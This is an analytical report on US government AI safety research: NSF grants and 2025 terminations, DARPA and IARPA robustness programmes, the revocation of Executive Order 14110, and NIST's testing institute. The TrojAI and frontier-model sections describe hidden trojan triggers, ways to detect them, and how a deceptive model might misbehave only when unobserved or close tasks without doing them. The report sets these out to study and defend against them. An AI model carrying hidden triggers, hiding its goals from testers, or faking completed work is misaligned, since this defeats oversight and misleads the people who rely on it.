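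The order did require the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, and some of the pilot's computing time went to safety. Drexel Magazine's *Guardrails for AI Technology* describes two Drexel University researchers in the first group of what appears to be this pilot. They were using brain-inspired machine learning to make language models more transparent and easier to oversee.

| Award or programme | Announced or offered | Known to be awarded | Started | Link to the order |
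|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first round | $10 million | $10.9 million | October 2023 | Call predates it |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, second round | $10 million | At least $800,000 | 2024 | Same call |
| TRAILS | $20 million, with NIST | $20 million | 2023 | Predates it |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | $9 million | $6.2 million by August 2025 | May 2024 | Follows it, but not required by it |
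| NAIRR pilot | Computing time and other resources | No cash total for safety | January 2024 | Required by it |

Executive Order 14110 had created few of the NSF's AI safety grants, so its revocation in January 2025 did not end them. A separate change in the agency's priorities put them at risk.

### Grant terminations in 2025 and 2026

On April 18, 2025, NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, published a new statement of the agency's priorities, and NSF cancelled hundreds of grants that it said did not fit them. *Updates on Priorities* (NSF, 2025) lists diversity programmes, environmental justice and research on misinformation as examples of what the agency was cutting, and describes AI as one of the administration's priorities. Researchers who lost a grant on these grounds could not appeal to NSF.

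By May 21, 2025, NSF had terminated 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* (2025). Almost half of them, 839, were in science education. Computing lost much less. *NSF Summary*, by the grant-tracking project Grant Witness, counted 85 grants from the computing directorate, worth $44.6 million, in an earlier tally of about 1,040 terminations.

The clearest individual case involving AI was a grant for research on AI literacy, not safety. Zimmer and Miller (2025) reported in the New York Times that Casey Fiesler, of the University of Colorado Boulder, had lost the grant more than a year before it was due to end. NSF gave her no official explanation, and she suspected that the cause was the word "misinformation" in the abstract. Eric Wustrow, an engineer at the same university who lost a grant on internet censorship abroad, wondered whether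 officials had searched for certain words and ignored the context. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* quotes him and includes NSF's denial that it had a list of words for researchers to avoid.

If Wustrow was right, alignment research was also at risk. People who work on models that invent facts, a standard alignment problem, often use the same vocabulary as people who study political falsehoods. Zhao and Zhang at Illinois described one purpose of their safety grant as helping to "mitigate misinformation". A keyword search would flag that description as readily as Fiesler's, although Zhao and Zhang study whether a chatbot gives a patient the right diagnosis.

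Grants chosen for their scientific merit were also at risk, whatever their content, if the administration was in dispute with the university that held them. AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) counted nearly 200 Harvard grants among the terminations. Later in 2025, NSF suspended many grants at UCLA, and Grant Witness' *NSF Grant Suspensions at UCLA total $90M lost in value* lists computing among the worst-affected fields. Harvard and UCLA led the only two projects about generative AI in the first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems round. The totals cover whole universities, so they do not establish that NSF stopped either project. Federal judges later ordered the government to restore grants at both universities.

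Terminations continued on a smaller scale in 2026. Grant Witness (2026) found 19 new ones in April and May. It also reported suspensions at the University of California, Berkeley, a partner in two first-round safety projects. These suspensions do not appear in public grant records because they are not final actions, and NSF had not updated its list of terminated grants since June 2025. The fact that no AI safety grants appear on the public lists is therefore weak evidence that all of them survived.

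The evidence about particular awards is better. HigherGov listed the National Deep Inference Fabric as ongoing in August 2025, after the largest wave of terminations. Grant Engine lists an award with the same description as the Nebraska and Augusta project and an end date of July 2027. TRAILS was making new grants in August 2026. On this evidence, the administration did not set out to cancel AI safety research, but the cancellations made all university research less secure, including safety research.

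### The 2026 budget and the research resource

Zhang (2025), in *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science*, reported that the administration's budget request for fiscal year 2026 would increase AI funding in many of NSF's research directorates while cutting those directorates' overall budgets by 40 to 75 percent. The cuts might have harmed AI safety even if the AI budgets had grown, because most grantees in the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme came from older fields, such as control theory, that rely on NSF's general budgets to train students and support basic research.

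Congress rejected the administration's request to cut NSF's overall budget by about 55 percent and appropriated $8.75 billion, according to Granted AI, a company that sells services to grant applicants. The previous year's budget was roughly $9 billion. The company also reported that NSF had made 613 new grants at one point in the fiscal year, about a fifth of its usual pace. This is a partial count from a commercial source, but if it's roughly right, Congress preserved most of NSF's funding but did not ensure that researchers received it on time.

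Congress also provided money for NAIRR, which NSF had been running as a pilot on existing budgets and donated resources. MacKenzie, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reported in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* that the House had passed a bill with $30 million in new funding for NAIRR. The bill became law in January 2026, about when the two-year pilot was due to end. MacKenzie does not say whether the $30 million is in the act itself or only in the explanatory statement, so it may not be legally binding.

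The $30 million is for AI research in general. It can pay for an interpretability experiment or a chemist's simulation, and the share that goes to safety will depend on how NSF writes each call for proposals. The first NAIRR call, in 2024, gave preference to safety projects. But in the summer of 2025, *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* listed four initiatives in response to the Action Plan, including a new phase of NAIRR to "supercharge AI innovation". None is described as covering interpretability, control or alignment, though one is a set of testbeds for evaluating AI systems "with transparency and rigor". NSF is, however, involved in AI Forge, DARPA's programme on those subjects.

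In July 2025 NSF announced $100 million for five new AI institutes, about as much for each as it had given in 2023 to TRAILS, an institute for trustworthy AI. Stone listed the new institutes' purposes as basic AI research and applications in health, education, chemistry and materials science. His list did not include trust or safety.

### From "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, and NSF began replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in its public communications. NSF's web page *Super Intelligence* now describes the agency as an investor in "super intelligence research since the early 1960s". NSF is using the term as a new name for the whole field of AI, while AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses human abilities. The National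 AI Research Institutes and the National AI Research Resource still have "AI" in their names.

NSF says it spends more than $700 million a year on AI research. The announced funding for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the National Deep Inference Fabric and TRAILS totals $49 million, including the private gift. Spread over five years, that is about $10 million a year, or 1.4 percent of NSF's figure. This estimate leaves out safety projects funded through general competitions, such as the one at Cornell, but includes all of TRAILS, even though most of its latest projects are not technical safety research.

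The new name does not change the terms of any existing grant, but it makes the spending harder to follow, because anyone who searches NSF's records for AI safety will now have to look under two names.

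## Defence and intelligence programmes on robust and explainable AI

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies funded research on explaining, testing and protecting AI systems for years before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and they continued after Trump revoked it. Neither president's strategy created these programmes, so they are a useful comparison. If the January 2025 change of strategy redirected safety research across the government, some sign of it should appear in these programmes too.

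DARPA ran four of the programmes: Explainable AI, GARD, AIQ and SABER. The other two, TrojAI and BENGAL, belong to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a smaller agency under the Director of National Intelligence that funds outside teams much as DARPA does.

### Explainable AI and GARD

DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, investigated whether machine-learning systems could give users reasons for their outputs without becoming less accurate. Teams had to build such systems and test whether explanations helped people understand a system and make better decisions with it. Users preferred systems that came with explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only on tasks hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of reading an explanation could make them do worse. An explanation can also help a user without accurately describing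 what happened inside the model.

DARPA began GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) in 2020, while it was expanding its AI work. The agency had committed $2 billion to a campaign called AI Next in 2018, according to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025). In its fiscal year 2020 budget request, *Information & Communications Technology* (2019), DARPA attributed growth in one of its applied-research budgets to new AI programmes.

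DARPA's GARD programme dealt with inputs designed to fool a model, such as an altered image that a camera system misreads. Researchers had announced many defences that others soon broke, often because the original tests were too weak. DARPA therefore asked for defences that would work against broad families of deceptive inputs, a theory of why they worked, and a common way to test them. The main public product was the testing software, which DARPA released for free in 2021.

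### AIQ

DARPA (2024) announced Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) on May 29, 2024, and published the solicitation a week later. The programme investigates whether mathematics can guarantee what a generative AI system can do.

Suppose a hospital tests a chatbot on 1,000 questions about drug doses and it gets 900 right. If the questions are a random sample of those that staff will ask, the chatbot's true accuracy is very likely within about two percentage points of 90 percent. The test doesn't guarantee that accuracy if staff ask different kinds of questions. Extending the guarantee to those questions would require a theory of which questions are alike for the model, and nobody has one. DARPA's solicitation divides the problem into three levels: a specific problem, a class of problems and a "natural class". For the hospital, these might be one dose calculation, all dose calculations,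 and the wider ability to reason about quantities.

DARPA wanted two kinds of team, according to *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, the New Jersey Institute of Technology's summary of the call. Mathematicians, statisticians and theoretical computer scientists would develop the guarantees, while computational, cognitive and behavioural scientists would develop ways to evaluate models and check the first group's results at scale. DARPA also planned to work with NIST and with other parts of the Defense Department, according to GovConWire's *Diving Into 3 Key DARPA AI Programs*.

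The teams have to assess capabilities "without access to internals", according to the aim reproduced in HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*. This is nearly the opposite of the approach behind the National Deep Inference Fabric. It has a practical advantage, because a method that needs only inputs and outputs could also work on closed models.

DARPA signed AIQ contracts about four months after the revocation. SAM Daily, a digest of federal contract notices, lists an award to the research institute SRI International on May 15, 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). Kitware, a software company, won a three-year contract worth up to $3.7 million that month, and DARPA received 13 bids, according to HigherGov's *HR001125CE017*. Kitware is to lead the programme's testing and build an evaluation toolkit, according to the company's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models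 for High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

AIQ has not yet delivered the guarantees. Its manager, Patrick Shafto, gave a keynote in 2026 on the first year's progress, titled *Combining theory and benchmarks*. He wrote in the abstract that there was still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". He promised to describe promising approaches, but the abstract does not report that any team has produced a guarantee.

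### SABER

DARPA published its first notice about SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) on January 29, 2025, nine days after Trump revoked Biden's order, according to GovernmentContracts.us' *Future Program* (2025). It asked for proposals in March. Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 had called for this kind of research and may have influenced SABER, but a DARPA programme usually takes more than three months to prepare, so officials had probably begun planning it before the memorandum.

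The technical question is how vulnerable military AI would be to an enemy who set out to defeat it. DARPA notes on its *SABER* page that much earlier work concerned natural causes of failure, such as conditions that differ from the training data. Researchers had also deliberately tricked AI systems, but DARPA pointed out in March 2025 that they had mostly done so in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model's inner workings, neither of which an enemy would usually have.

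Under DARPA's SABER solicitation, performers have to survey, select, develop and combine tools for an operational AI red team, which would then assess autonomous ground and air systems under realistic conditions. DARPA defines the programme's goal as the red team itself, so SABER is mostly evaluation.

The defence contractor BAE Systems won a SABER contract dated February 1, 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) put the contract's value at $3.9 million. The work is too recent to have produced a main finding.

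### TrojAI and BENGAL

Of these programmes, TrojAI has the fullest published results. It studies AI trojans, which are hidden flaws that someone plants in a model so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. For example, a model that screens network traffic for intruders might work well in every test but ignore any traffic carrying a secret mark. Someone who downloaded the model from a public repository would have no reason to suspect the flaw.

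IARPA presented the idea for the programme to possible bidders in February 2019 and started work in 2020 (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). At first, teams only had to determine whether a finished model contained a trojan, without seeing its training data. In 2022, IARPA added a second phase, in which teams also had to remove the trojan without making the model much less accurate. The work had ended by January 2026, when the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, was published. The report lists DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, among developments since the programme ended.

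IARPA had the teams develop their detectors on specially made sets of models and posted their results on a public leaderboard hosted by NIST. Evaluators tested the detectors on models that the teams had not seen. Because the evaluators had planted the trojans themselves, they knew which models contained them and could score each detector exactly, which is possible in few areas of AI safety.

Two methods of detecting trojans emerged. Weight analysis searches a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the investigator has other models for comparison, but in large models the trojan's traces become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would cause a suspected misbehaviour. It needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful method in the programme's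 competitions.

The less encouraging findings may matter more. Trojan detectors that worked on images often failed on language, and adapting them took a lot of extra work. Nobody found a way to remove a trojan and be certain that the model was clean afterwards. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and consider traditional detection obsolete for them, because the possible inputs are so numerous and the triggers can be so subtle.

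The teams also found "natural" trojans, which arise without anyone planting them. For example, a model can learn to identify cows by the grass they usually appear on, and an attacker could exploit this shortcut just like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that some of the detection methods can therefore help find and fix ordinary safety flaws.

IARPA introduced BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) to bidders in October 2023, the month Biden signed his order, in response to the spread of language models. Intelligence analysts want to use chatbots to summarise large amounts of material, and IARPA asked teams to measure and reduce the risk that the chatbots would mislead analysts or expose secrets. The topics included bias, invented facts, the protection of sensitive information and the handling of untrustworthy sources. The work is closer to everyday alignment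 than most of TrojAI, because a chatbot can mislead its user by inventing a source even when no attacker is involved. IARPA does not appear to have published an overall account of BENGAL's results like the one for TrojAI.

### Budgets before and after the revocation

DARPA's budgets are public, but those from before and after the revocation are difficult to compare. Until fiscal year 2025, AIQ and SABER appear to have been part of a project called Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis, within the agency's applied-research line for information technology. HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology* describes the project as including the "quantification of generative AI capabilities" and the robustness of battlefield AI. In the fiscal year 2026 budget, the first the Trump administration prepared, DARPA replaced most of its research lines with new ones. The AI project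 kept its name but moved to a line called Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics, which HigherGov describes as also covering quantum technology, materials, microelectronics and cyber security.

The basic-research lines changed in the same way. HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences* shows no funding in the 2026 request for the old line, which included work on AI robustness. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities* describes its successor, which includes AI assurance and had a request of $360.5 million. Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026) describes similar changes in the agency's later-stage work, where projects presented as new continued old ones.

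The table combines HigherGov's figures for 2024 and 2025 with the actual, enacted and requested amounts in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the Pentagon's summary of its research budget. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| DARPA budget line | 2024 actual | 2025 enacted | 2025 actual | 2026 total | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Research Sciences (old, basic) | 280.5 | 293.1 | 280.0 | Replaced | Replaced |
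| Information & Communications Technology (old, applied) | 317.9 | 364.8 | 353.0 | Replaced | Replaced |
| Emerging Opportunities (new, basic) | None | None | None | 357.6 | 387.6 |
| Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics (new, applied) | None | None | None | 1,568.4 | 1,624.5 |

The merger of budget lines accounts for most of the more than fourfold increase in applied research funding that the table shows for 2026. The old lines for information technology, electronics and materials, which covered roughly the same subjects as the new one, totalled $1.28 billion in 2025. Congress gave the new line $1.32 billion in its regular 2026 appropriation, plus $250 million from the tax and spending law of July 2025. The basic-research line also absorbed a medical programme. On a like-for-like basis, DARPA's basic research funding fell slightly, from $366 million to $358 million.

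DARPA's total budget rose from $4.41 billion in 2025 to $4.79 billion in 2026, and the administration requested $5.04 billion for 2027. Without the money from the July 2025 law, the 2026 total would have been $4.32 billion, slightly below the 2025 total. These changes are not evidence of a cut or an increase aimed at AI safety.

The old information-technology budget line fell most sharply before the revocation of Biden's order, from $464 million in 2022 to $318 million in 2024, the fiscal year in which he signed it. It recovered in 2025. The line also paid for quantum computing and cyber security, so the fall is weak evidence about AI.

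Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, a DARPA programme, develops autonomous systems that combine neural networks with explicit logical rules so that people can trust them more. Forecast International, using DARPA's budget justification, puts its funding at $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in the 2026 request. A planned ending is at least as likely to explain the drop as a cut by the new administration, because the programme began in 2023 and DARPA normally closes its programmes after a few years.

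IARPA's budgets cannot be compared because the government publishes the total for national intelligence but classifies the agencies' detailed budgets. Solicitations and contracts provide clearer evidence than the budgets. DARPA continued AIQ, launched SABER within days of the revocation and signed contracts for both, so the revocation had no visible effect on either programme.

### What carries over to frontier models

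Continuity in these programmes matters for alignment only if their results apply to general-purpose models such as those behind commercial chatbots. The case for this is strongest for TrojAI. A model with a planted trojan behaves well in tests but badly in a situation the testers did not try, and a model that had learned to conceal an unwanted goal would look much the same from outside. Researchers can't easily obtain a model that deceives people without being made to, but they can make many trojaned models and find out which detectors work. Natural trojans are also relevant, because relying on grass to recognise cows is a simple case of what DARPA calls goal misgeneralisation.

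The case against using trojan detection to find deceptive models relies largely on TrojAI's own results. Its detectors did not transfer well even from images to text, and they became less useful as models grew. Weight analysis works best with reference models, and nobody has a frontier model that is known to be free of hidden goals. Investigators can search for a planted trigger because it is a fixed feature, but a deceptive model might decide when to misbehave by judging whether anyone was watching, so there may be no single trigger to find. Defenders who can't remove a known trojan are also unlikely to do better when they don't know whether a flaw exists.

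The gap is narrower for AIQ because DARPA designed it for generative AI from the start. If it succeeds, developers could state before release how reliably a model will perform a task. But AIQ addresses capability, and many alignment problems involve a capable model that uses its abilities for the wrong end. For example, an AI agent proven able to resolve customer complaints correctly might still close them without reading them.

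Of these programmes, SABER offers the least to alignment research. It is for discriminative AI, meaning systems that classify or recognise things instead of generating text or images. In its answers to bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA excluded language models and other foundation models from the scenarios. It said only that experience of red-teaming language models was probably of some relevance to bidders. Skills developed in SABER may also help with red-teaming language models, but a method for testing whether a drone under attack can recognise a vehicle will not show whether a chatbot is honest.

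When DARPA introduced AI Forge in June 2026, it argued that many national-security problems in AI lack immediate commercial uses and are not the main focus of private industry. This is the strongest reason for the government to fund work such as SABER, since few companies would otherwise pay to protect battlefield sensors. It also means that the further a programme moves towards problems only the military has, the less its findings will help the people who build general-purpose models.

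## The revocation of January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a separate order on AI, which dealt with the work agencies had already done under Biden's order. People often confuse Trump's two orders. The White House fact sheet on the January 23 order, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), credits that order with the revocation. The notes to the US Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, correctly attribute it to the January 20 order.

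### Two orders in four days

The January 20 order, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), lists 78 orders and memoranda from the Biden years. Executive Order 14110 is the fifty-ninth, between an order on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In his statement of purpose, Trump objected to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, border policy and climate policy, and did not mention AI. He told agency heads to end DEI work at once. He also told the directors of the White House's Domestic Policy Council and National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under the 78 documents.

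Biden's AI order had some connection to the complaint about DEI. Its eight principles included equity and civil rights, according to AGORA's archived copy, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and it cited a racial-equity order that Trump revoked in the same list. But Trump did not revoke all of Biden's AI policy that day. According to Counsel Stack, Biden's January 14 order on AI infrastructure stayed in force until July 2025.

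Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was issued on January 23 and is under two pages long. Section 2 sets the new policy in one sentence, "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Apart from the title of Biden's order, the text does not contain the word "safe" or "safety". It mentions research only in a reference to the country's "world-class research institutions".

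In section 4 of the order, Trump gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan for achieving AI dominance. The deadline was July 22, 2025, and the plan came out a day later.

Section 5 told the same three officials to review every action that agencies had taken under Biden's order and identify any that "are or may be inconsistent with" the dominance policy, or that obstructed it. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so. Until the changes were final, agencies had to grant "all available exemptions". An agency that needed months to repeal a regulation, for example, would have to excuse companies from it wherever the regulation allowed.

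The words "may be" made this test broad, but it applied to each action separately, and an agency could keep any work that passed. Trump set no deadline for completing the review and did not require the reviewers to publish their findings, so outsiders have to infer most of the decisions from what agencies did next.

### What a revocation cancels

Revoking an executive order withdraws the president's instructions but does not cancel an appropriation, which is a law. Biden's order had provided no money for safety research, and its revocation did not change the size of the accounts that agencies had been using. Both of Trump's orders also leave intact "the authority granted by law" to each agency. NSF's power to award grants and NIST's power to publish voluntary guidance come from statutes, so neither agency needed Biden's order to continue this work.

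For example, a NIST scientist who was drafting a red-teaming guideline when Trump took office would still have been paid from NIST's research account after the revocation, and NIST could still have lawfully published her guideline. But her managers would have lost their strongest reason for keeping her on it, a presidential order requiring the work. They could have let her finish or given her other work without any action from Congress.

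Grants and contracts that agencies had already signed did not depend on Biden's order either. NSF's grant terminations later in 2025 followed its own new statement of priorities.

According to the Biden White House, agencies had already finished most of the order's tasks, so the revocation could cancel only the unfinished ones and continuing duties, such as company reports.

### What ended and what continued

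The table gives the outcome for each main item and separates what documents establish from what is inference.

| Item | Outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Finished NIST guidance | Continued | Documented: NIST still publishes it |
| Draft NIST guidance on misuse | Apparently stalled | Documented to late 2025; the cause is uncertain |
| Company reporting duty | Ended | Inferred from both January orders |
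| Proposed Commerce rule | Not final when Trump took office | Documented; its loss of purpose is inferred |
| Energy Department test tools | Probably continued | Inferred from the department's remaining powers and instructions |
| Research-resource pilot | Continued | Documented: Congress later funded it |
| New AI institutes | Continued | Documented: NSF announced five more |
| October 2024 memorandum | Ended in June 2026 | Documented: Trump replaced it |
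| Budget office guidance | Rewritten in April 2025 | Documented: new memoranda |

NIST did not withdraw its finished guidance. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) is the companion on generative AI that Biden had ordered, and NIST released it on the day of the deadline. NIST updated its record of the document in April 2026, and the abstract still gives Biden's order as the reason for writing it. NIST's web page for the parent framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, also still lists the companion.

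NIST is revising the parent framework, *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, which it published in January 2023, before the order. According to a note added later to the document, the revision is a result of the Action Plan, which called for removing references to misinformation, DEI and climate change. In April 2026, NIST also began work on a new companion for operators of critical infrastructure. Biden had told the Department of Homeland Security to apply the same framework to that sector, so on this point the new administration's work continues in much the same direction.

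Guidance still in draft fared worse. On January 15, 2025, AISI released a second draft of voluntary guidelines to help developers keep attackers from misusing dangerous models. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) invited comments until March 15. AISI had taken about four months to revise the first draft in response to comments. As of late 2025, Digital Policy Alert's online tracker page, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, showed no further step after the comment period closed. The revocation may explain this, but so may the loss of staff at NIST and the renaming of AISI in the same months.

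The duty on companies to report on their largest models ended, although this conclusion is partly an inference. Trump had withdrawn Biden's instruction to require the reports, and the rule that would have written the duty into regulations was still a proposal when he took office, so it was not binding. The main complaint in his fact sheet was about "unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies", and the reporting duty was the most direct of these. The Defense Production Act, Biden's legal basis for the duty, is still law, so a president could order such reports again.

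Later policy is consistent with this. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and cybersecurity. *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, describes the order as favouring voluntary cooperation and disclaiming any authority to require licences or advance approval for AI models. Biden's reporting duty was neither a licence nor an approval, so the disclaimer alone would not rule out compulsory reports, but the preference for voluntary cooperation makes them unlikely.

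The Energy Department was already using its test tools by October 2024 and did not need an executive order to continue. Its testing instructions under that month's memorandum also remained in force after the revocation. The department therefore probably kept using the tools, but these facts do not show how much effort it put into improving them.

The pilot of the National AI Research Resource continued and later received money from Congress. The revocation removed the April 2025 deadline for the four AI institutes that Biden had ordered NSF to create, but the agency announced five more that July. Trump's fact sheet lists the creation of the first national AI research institutes among his first-term achievements, so the administration had little reason to treat the institutes as a Biden policy.

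Trump's January 23 order gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days, until March 24, 2025, to rewrite its AI guidance to match the dominance policy. Memorandum M-24-10 governed how agencies used AI, and M-24-18 governed how they bought it. The office replaced them in April with M-25-21 and M-25-22. This guidance affects alignment research only indirectly, through the requirements agencies set for the systems they use.

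### The memorandum that outlived the order

Revoking Executive Order 14110 did not revoke the National Security Memorandum of October 2024, a separate document that included an instruction to prioritise research on AI safety. On January 20, Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend by early March which to rescind. The White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* later made further cancellations, but the AI memorandum was not among them.

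It remained formally in force until June 5, 2026, when Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, confirms that NSPM-11 rescinded it. Eight federal bodies were therefore still under a presidential instruction to prioritize AI safety research "as appropriate" for more than sixteen months after the January 2025 revocation.

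The memorandum's testing deadlines fell in the same period. RAND's *The White House's Big Vision of AI Safety* (2024) describes a 210-day deadline for a plan to test, in classified settings, whether models could help create chemical and biological threats. That deadline fell in May 2025. The instruction survived, but this is weak evidence that the agency did the work, because the president had just condemned the policy behind it and the agency had little reason to hurry.

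NSPM-11 keeps some of the vocabulary of alignment. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists "assurance" as one of its four pillars, meaning that AI systems should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and safe from unauthorised interference. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) applies these standards to "fielded" systems, meaning those in use by agencies. An agency that must buy controllable systems may fund research on control, but it can also meet the standard by testing products and rejecting those that fail.

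The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to the Secretaries of War and Energy, among others, but not to the Secretary of Commerce or the director of NSF, whose agencies had received research instructions in Biden's memorandum. A memorandum can still assign tasks to agencies that are not listed as recipients. But Commerce's NIST and NSF, which do most of the government's civilian work on AI safety, are no longer among the main recipients.

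### What research lost

The clearest loss was the mandate for testing. Between January 20 and July 23, 2025, NIST's AI work had no presidential strategy behind it and faced a review that might find fault with it. An official who finished a safety guideline in those months risked a White House objection, while waiting carried little risk. This incentive is an inference from the two January orders, but the stalled guidance on misuse is consistent with it.

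The mandate returned in a different form. In March 2026, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) described the agency's tasks under the Action Plan, including the science of evaluating AI models. In September 2026, NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence") still listed testing for trustworthiness first among five areas of work. NIST was also taking comments on a new framework for evaluating AI systems. Its measurement work therefore survived the change of strategy, even if it slowed.

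The revocation affected interpretability and control research much less, because Biden's order had not told any agency to fund it. The research lost only the indirect support of the requirement that companies report their tests, and the government lost a compulsory source of information on those tests. Nobody has measured how much alignment research companies did because of this requirement, and they had commercial reasons to do some of it anyway.

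The revocation also weakened coordination between agencies. Biden's order had required NIST to work with the Energy Department and NSF on testing facilities, and had set up a White House AI Council to oversee the agencies. Both arrangements lost their legal basis when Trump revoked it. Trump gave three advisers joint responsibility for the review and the action plan, but did not create a standing body to replace the council. Agencies could still cooperate voluntarily. Neither January order abolished any jobs, so they do not explain the staff losses at NIST in 2025.

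The effect on grant-makers is the hardest to establish. The safety theme of the research-resource pilot's first call echoed the title of Biden's order, which suggests that officials took the theme from the president. After the revocation, they had less reason to choose it again. A later call dropped the theme, and NSF set no further deadlines for its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants, but the evidence does not link either change to the revocation.

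### The administration's reasons and the replies

The administration gave two main reasons for the revocation in a White House fact sheet. It said that Biden's order imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control" on AI companies, which would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership, and that AI must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Neither objection concerns technical safety research, and the fact sheet highlights Trump's first-term commitment to double investment in AI research.

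The complaint about burdens has some merit, since companies did have to report and the proposed rule would have added to that work. But "control" overstates the reporting requirement, which exempted almost everyone and gave Commerce no power over training or releases. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, Trump credited his administration with removing constraints on researchers as well as developers. Few researchers are likely to have noticed a difference, although the lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences might have applied to some groups outside industry.

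Supporters of the revocation also argued that the dangers were speculative. A comment in the newsletter article *White House Orders Muscular AI Policy* describes Biden's order as guarding against "hypothetical, rather than actual, AI risks". This is a reasonable objection to imposing heavy duties on companies, but a poor objection to research, since a government finds out whether a hypothetical risk is real by testing for it.

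Critics mostly defended other parts of the order. Governing reported fears that the revocation would let AI spread unchecked, citing protections against biased algorithms as an example of what Trump had scrapped. When NSPM-11 replaced the October 2024 memorandum, EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Two Council on Foreign Relations fellows gave NSPM-11 a mixed review in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, describing it as part of a wider effort to speed up AI development, reduce oversight and stay ahead of China.

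## The AI testing institute at NIST and its budget

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) carried out much of the testing that Biden's strategy called for, and in late 2026 it was still operating at NIST under its third name. Executive Order 14110 gave testing tasks to the Secretary of Commerce and NIST but did not create the institute. Two days later, on November 1, 2023, the Commerce Department announced that it would set up an institute to do them.

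The institute has only ever existed by decision of the Secretary of Commerce, without a president's order or an act of Congress establishing it. Trump could not abolish it by revoking Biden's order, but any later secretary could change its name, mission and leadership without a vote in Congress. Howard Lutnick, Trump's Secretary of Commerce, did so in June 2025.

### Agreements and tests in 2024

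Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had worked on the order, became AISI's director in February 2024. In April the department appointed Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. His main task at AISI, however, was to design and run tests of the most advanced models. He was also to advise on reducing the risks the tests revealed.

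The department launched a consortium to support the institute in February 2024, with more than 200 companies, universities and non-profits. Each member signed a research agreement with NIST and offered its expertise to working groups on subjects such as red-teaming and labelling AI-generated content. This gave AISI access to far more specialists than it could have hired.

The institute gained access to unreleased models through agreements it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Unlike the reporting duty in Biden's order, the agreements let government scientists test major new models themselves, before and after release, and work with the companies to reduce the risks they found. The agreements were voluntary, so a company that disliked the results could decline to share its next model.

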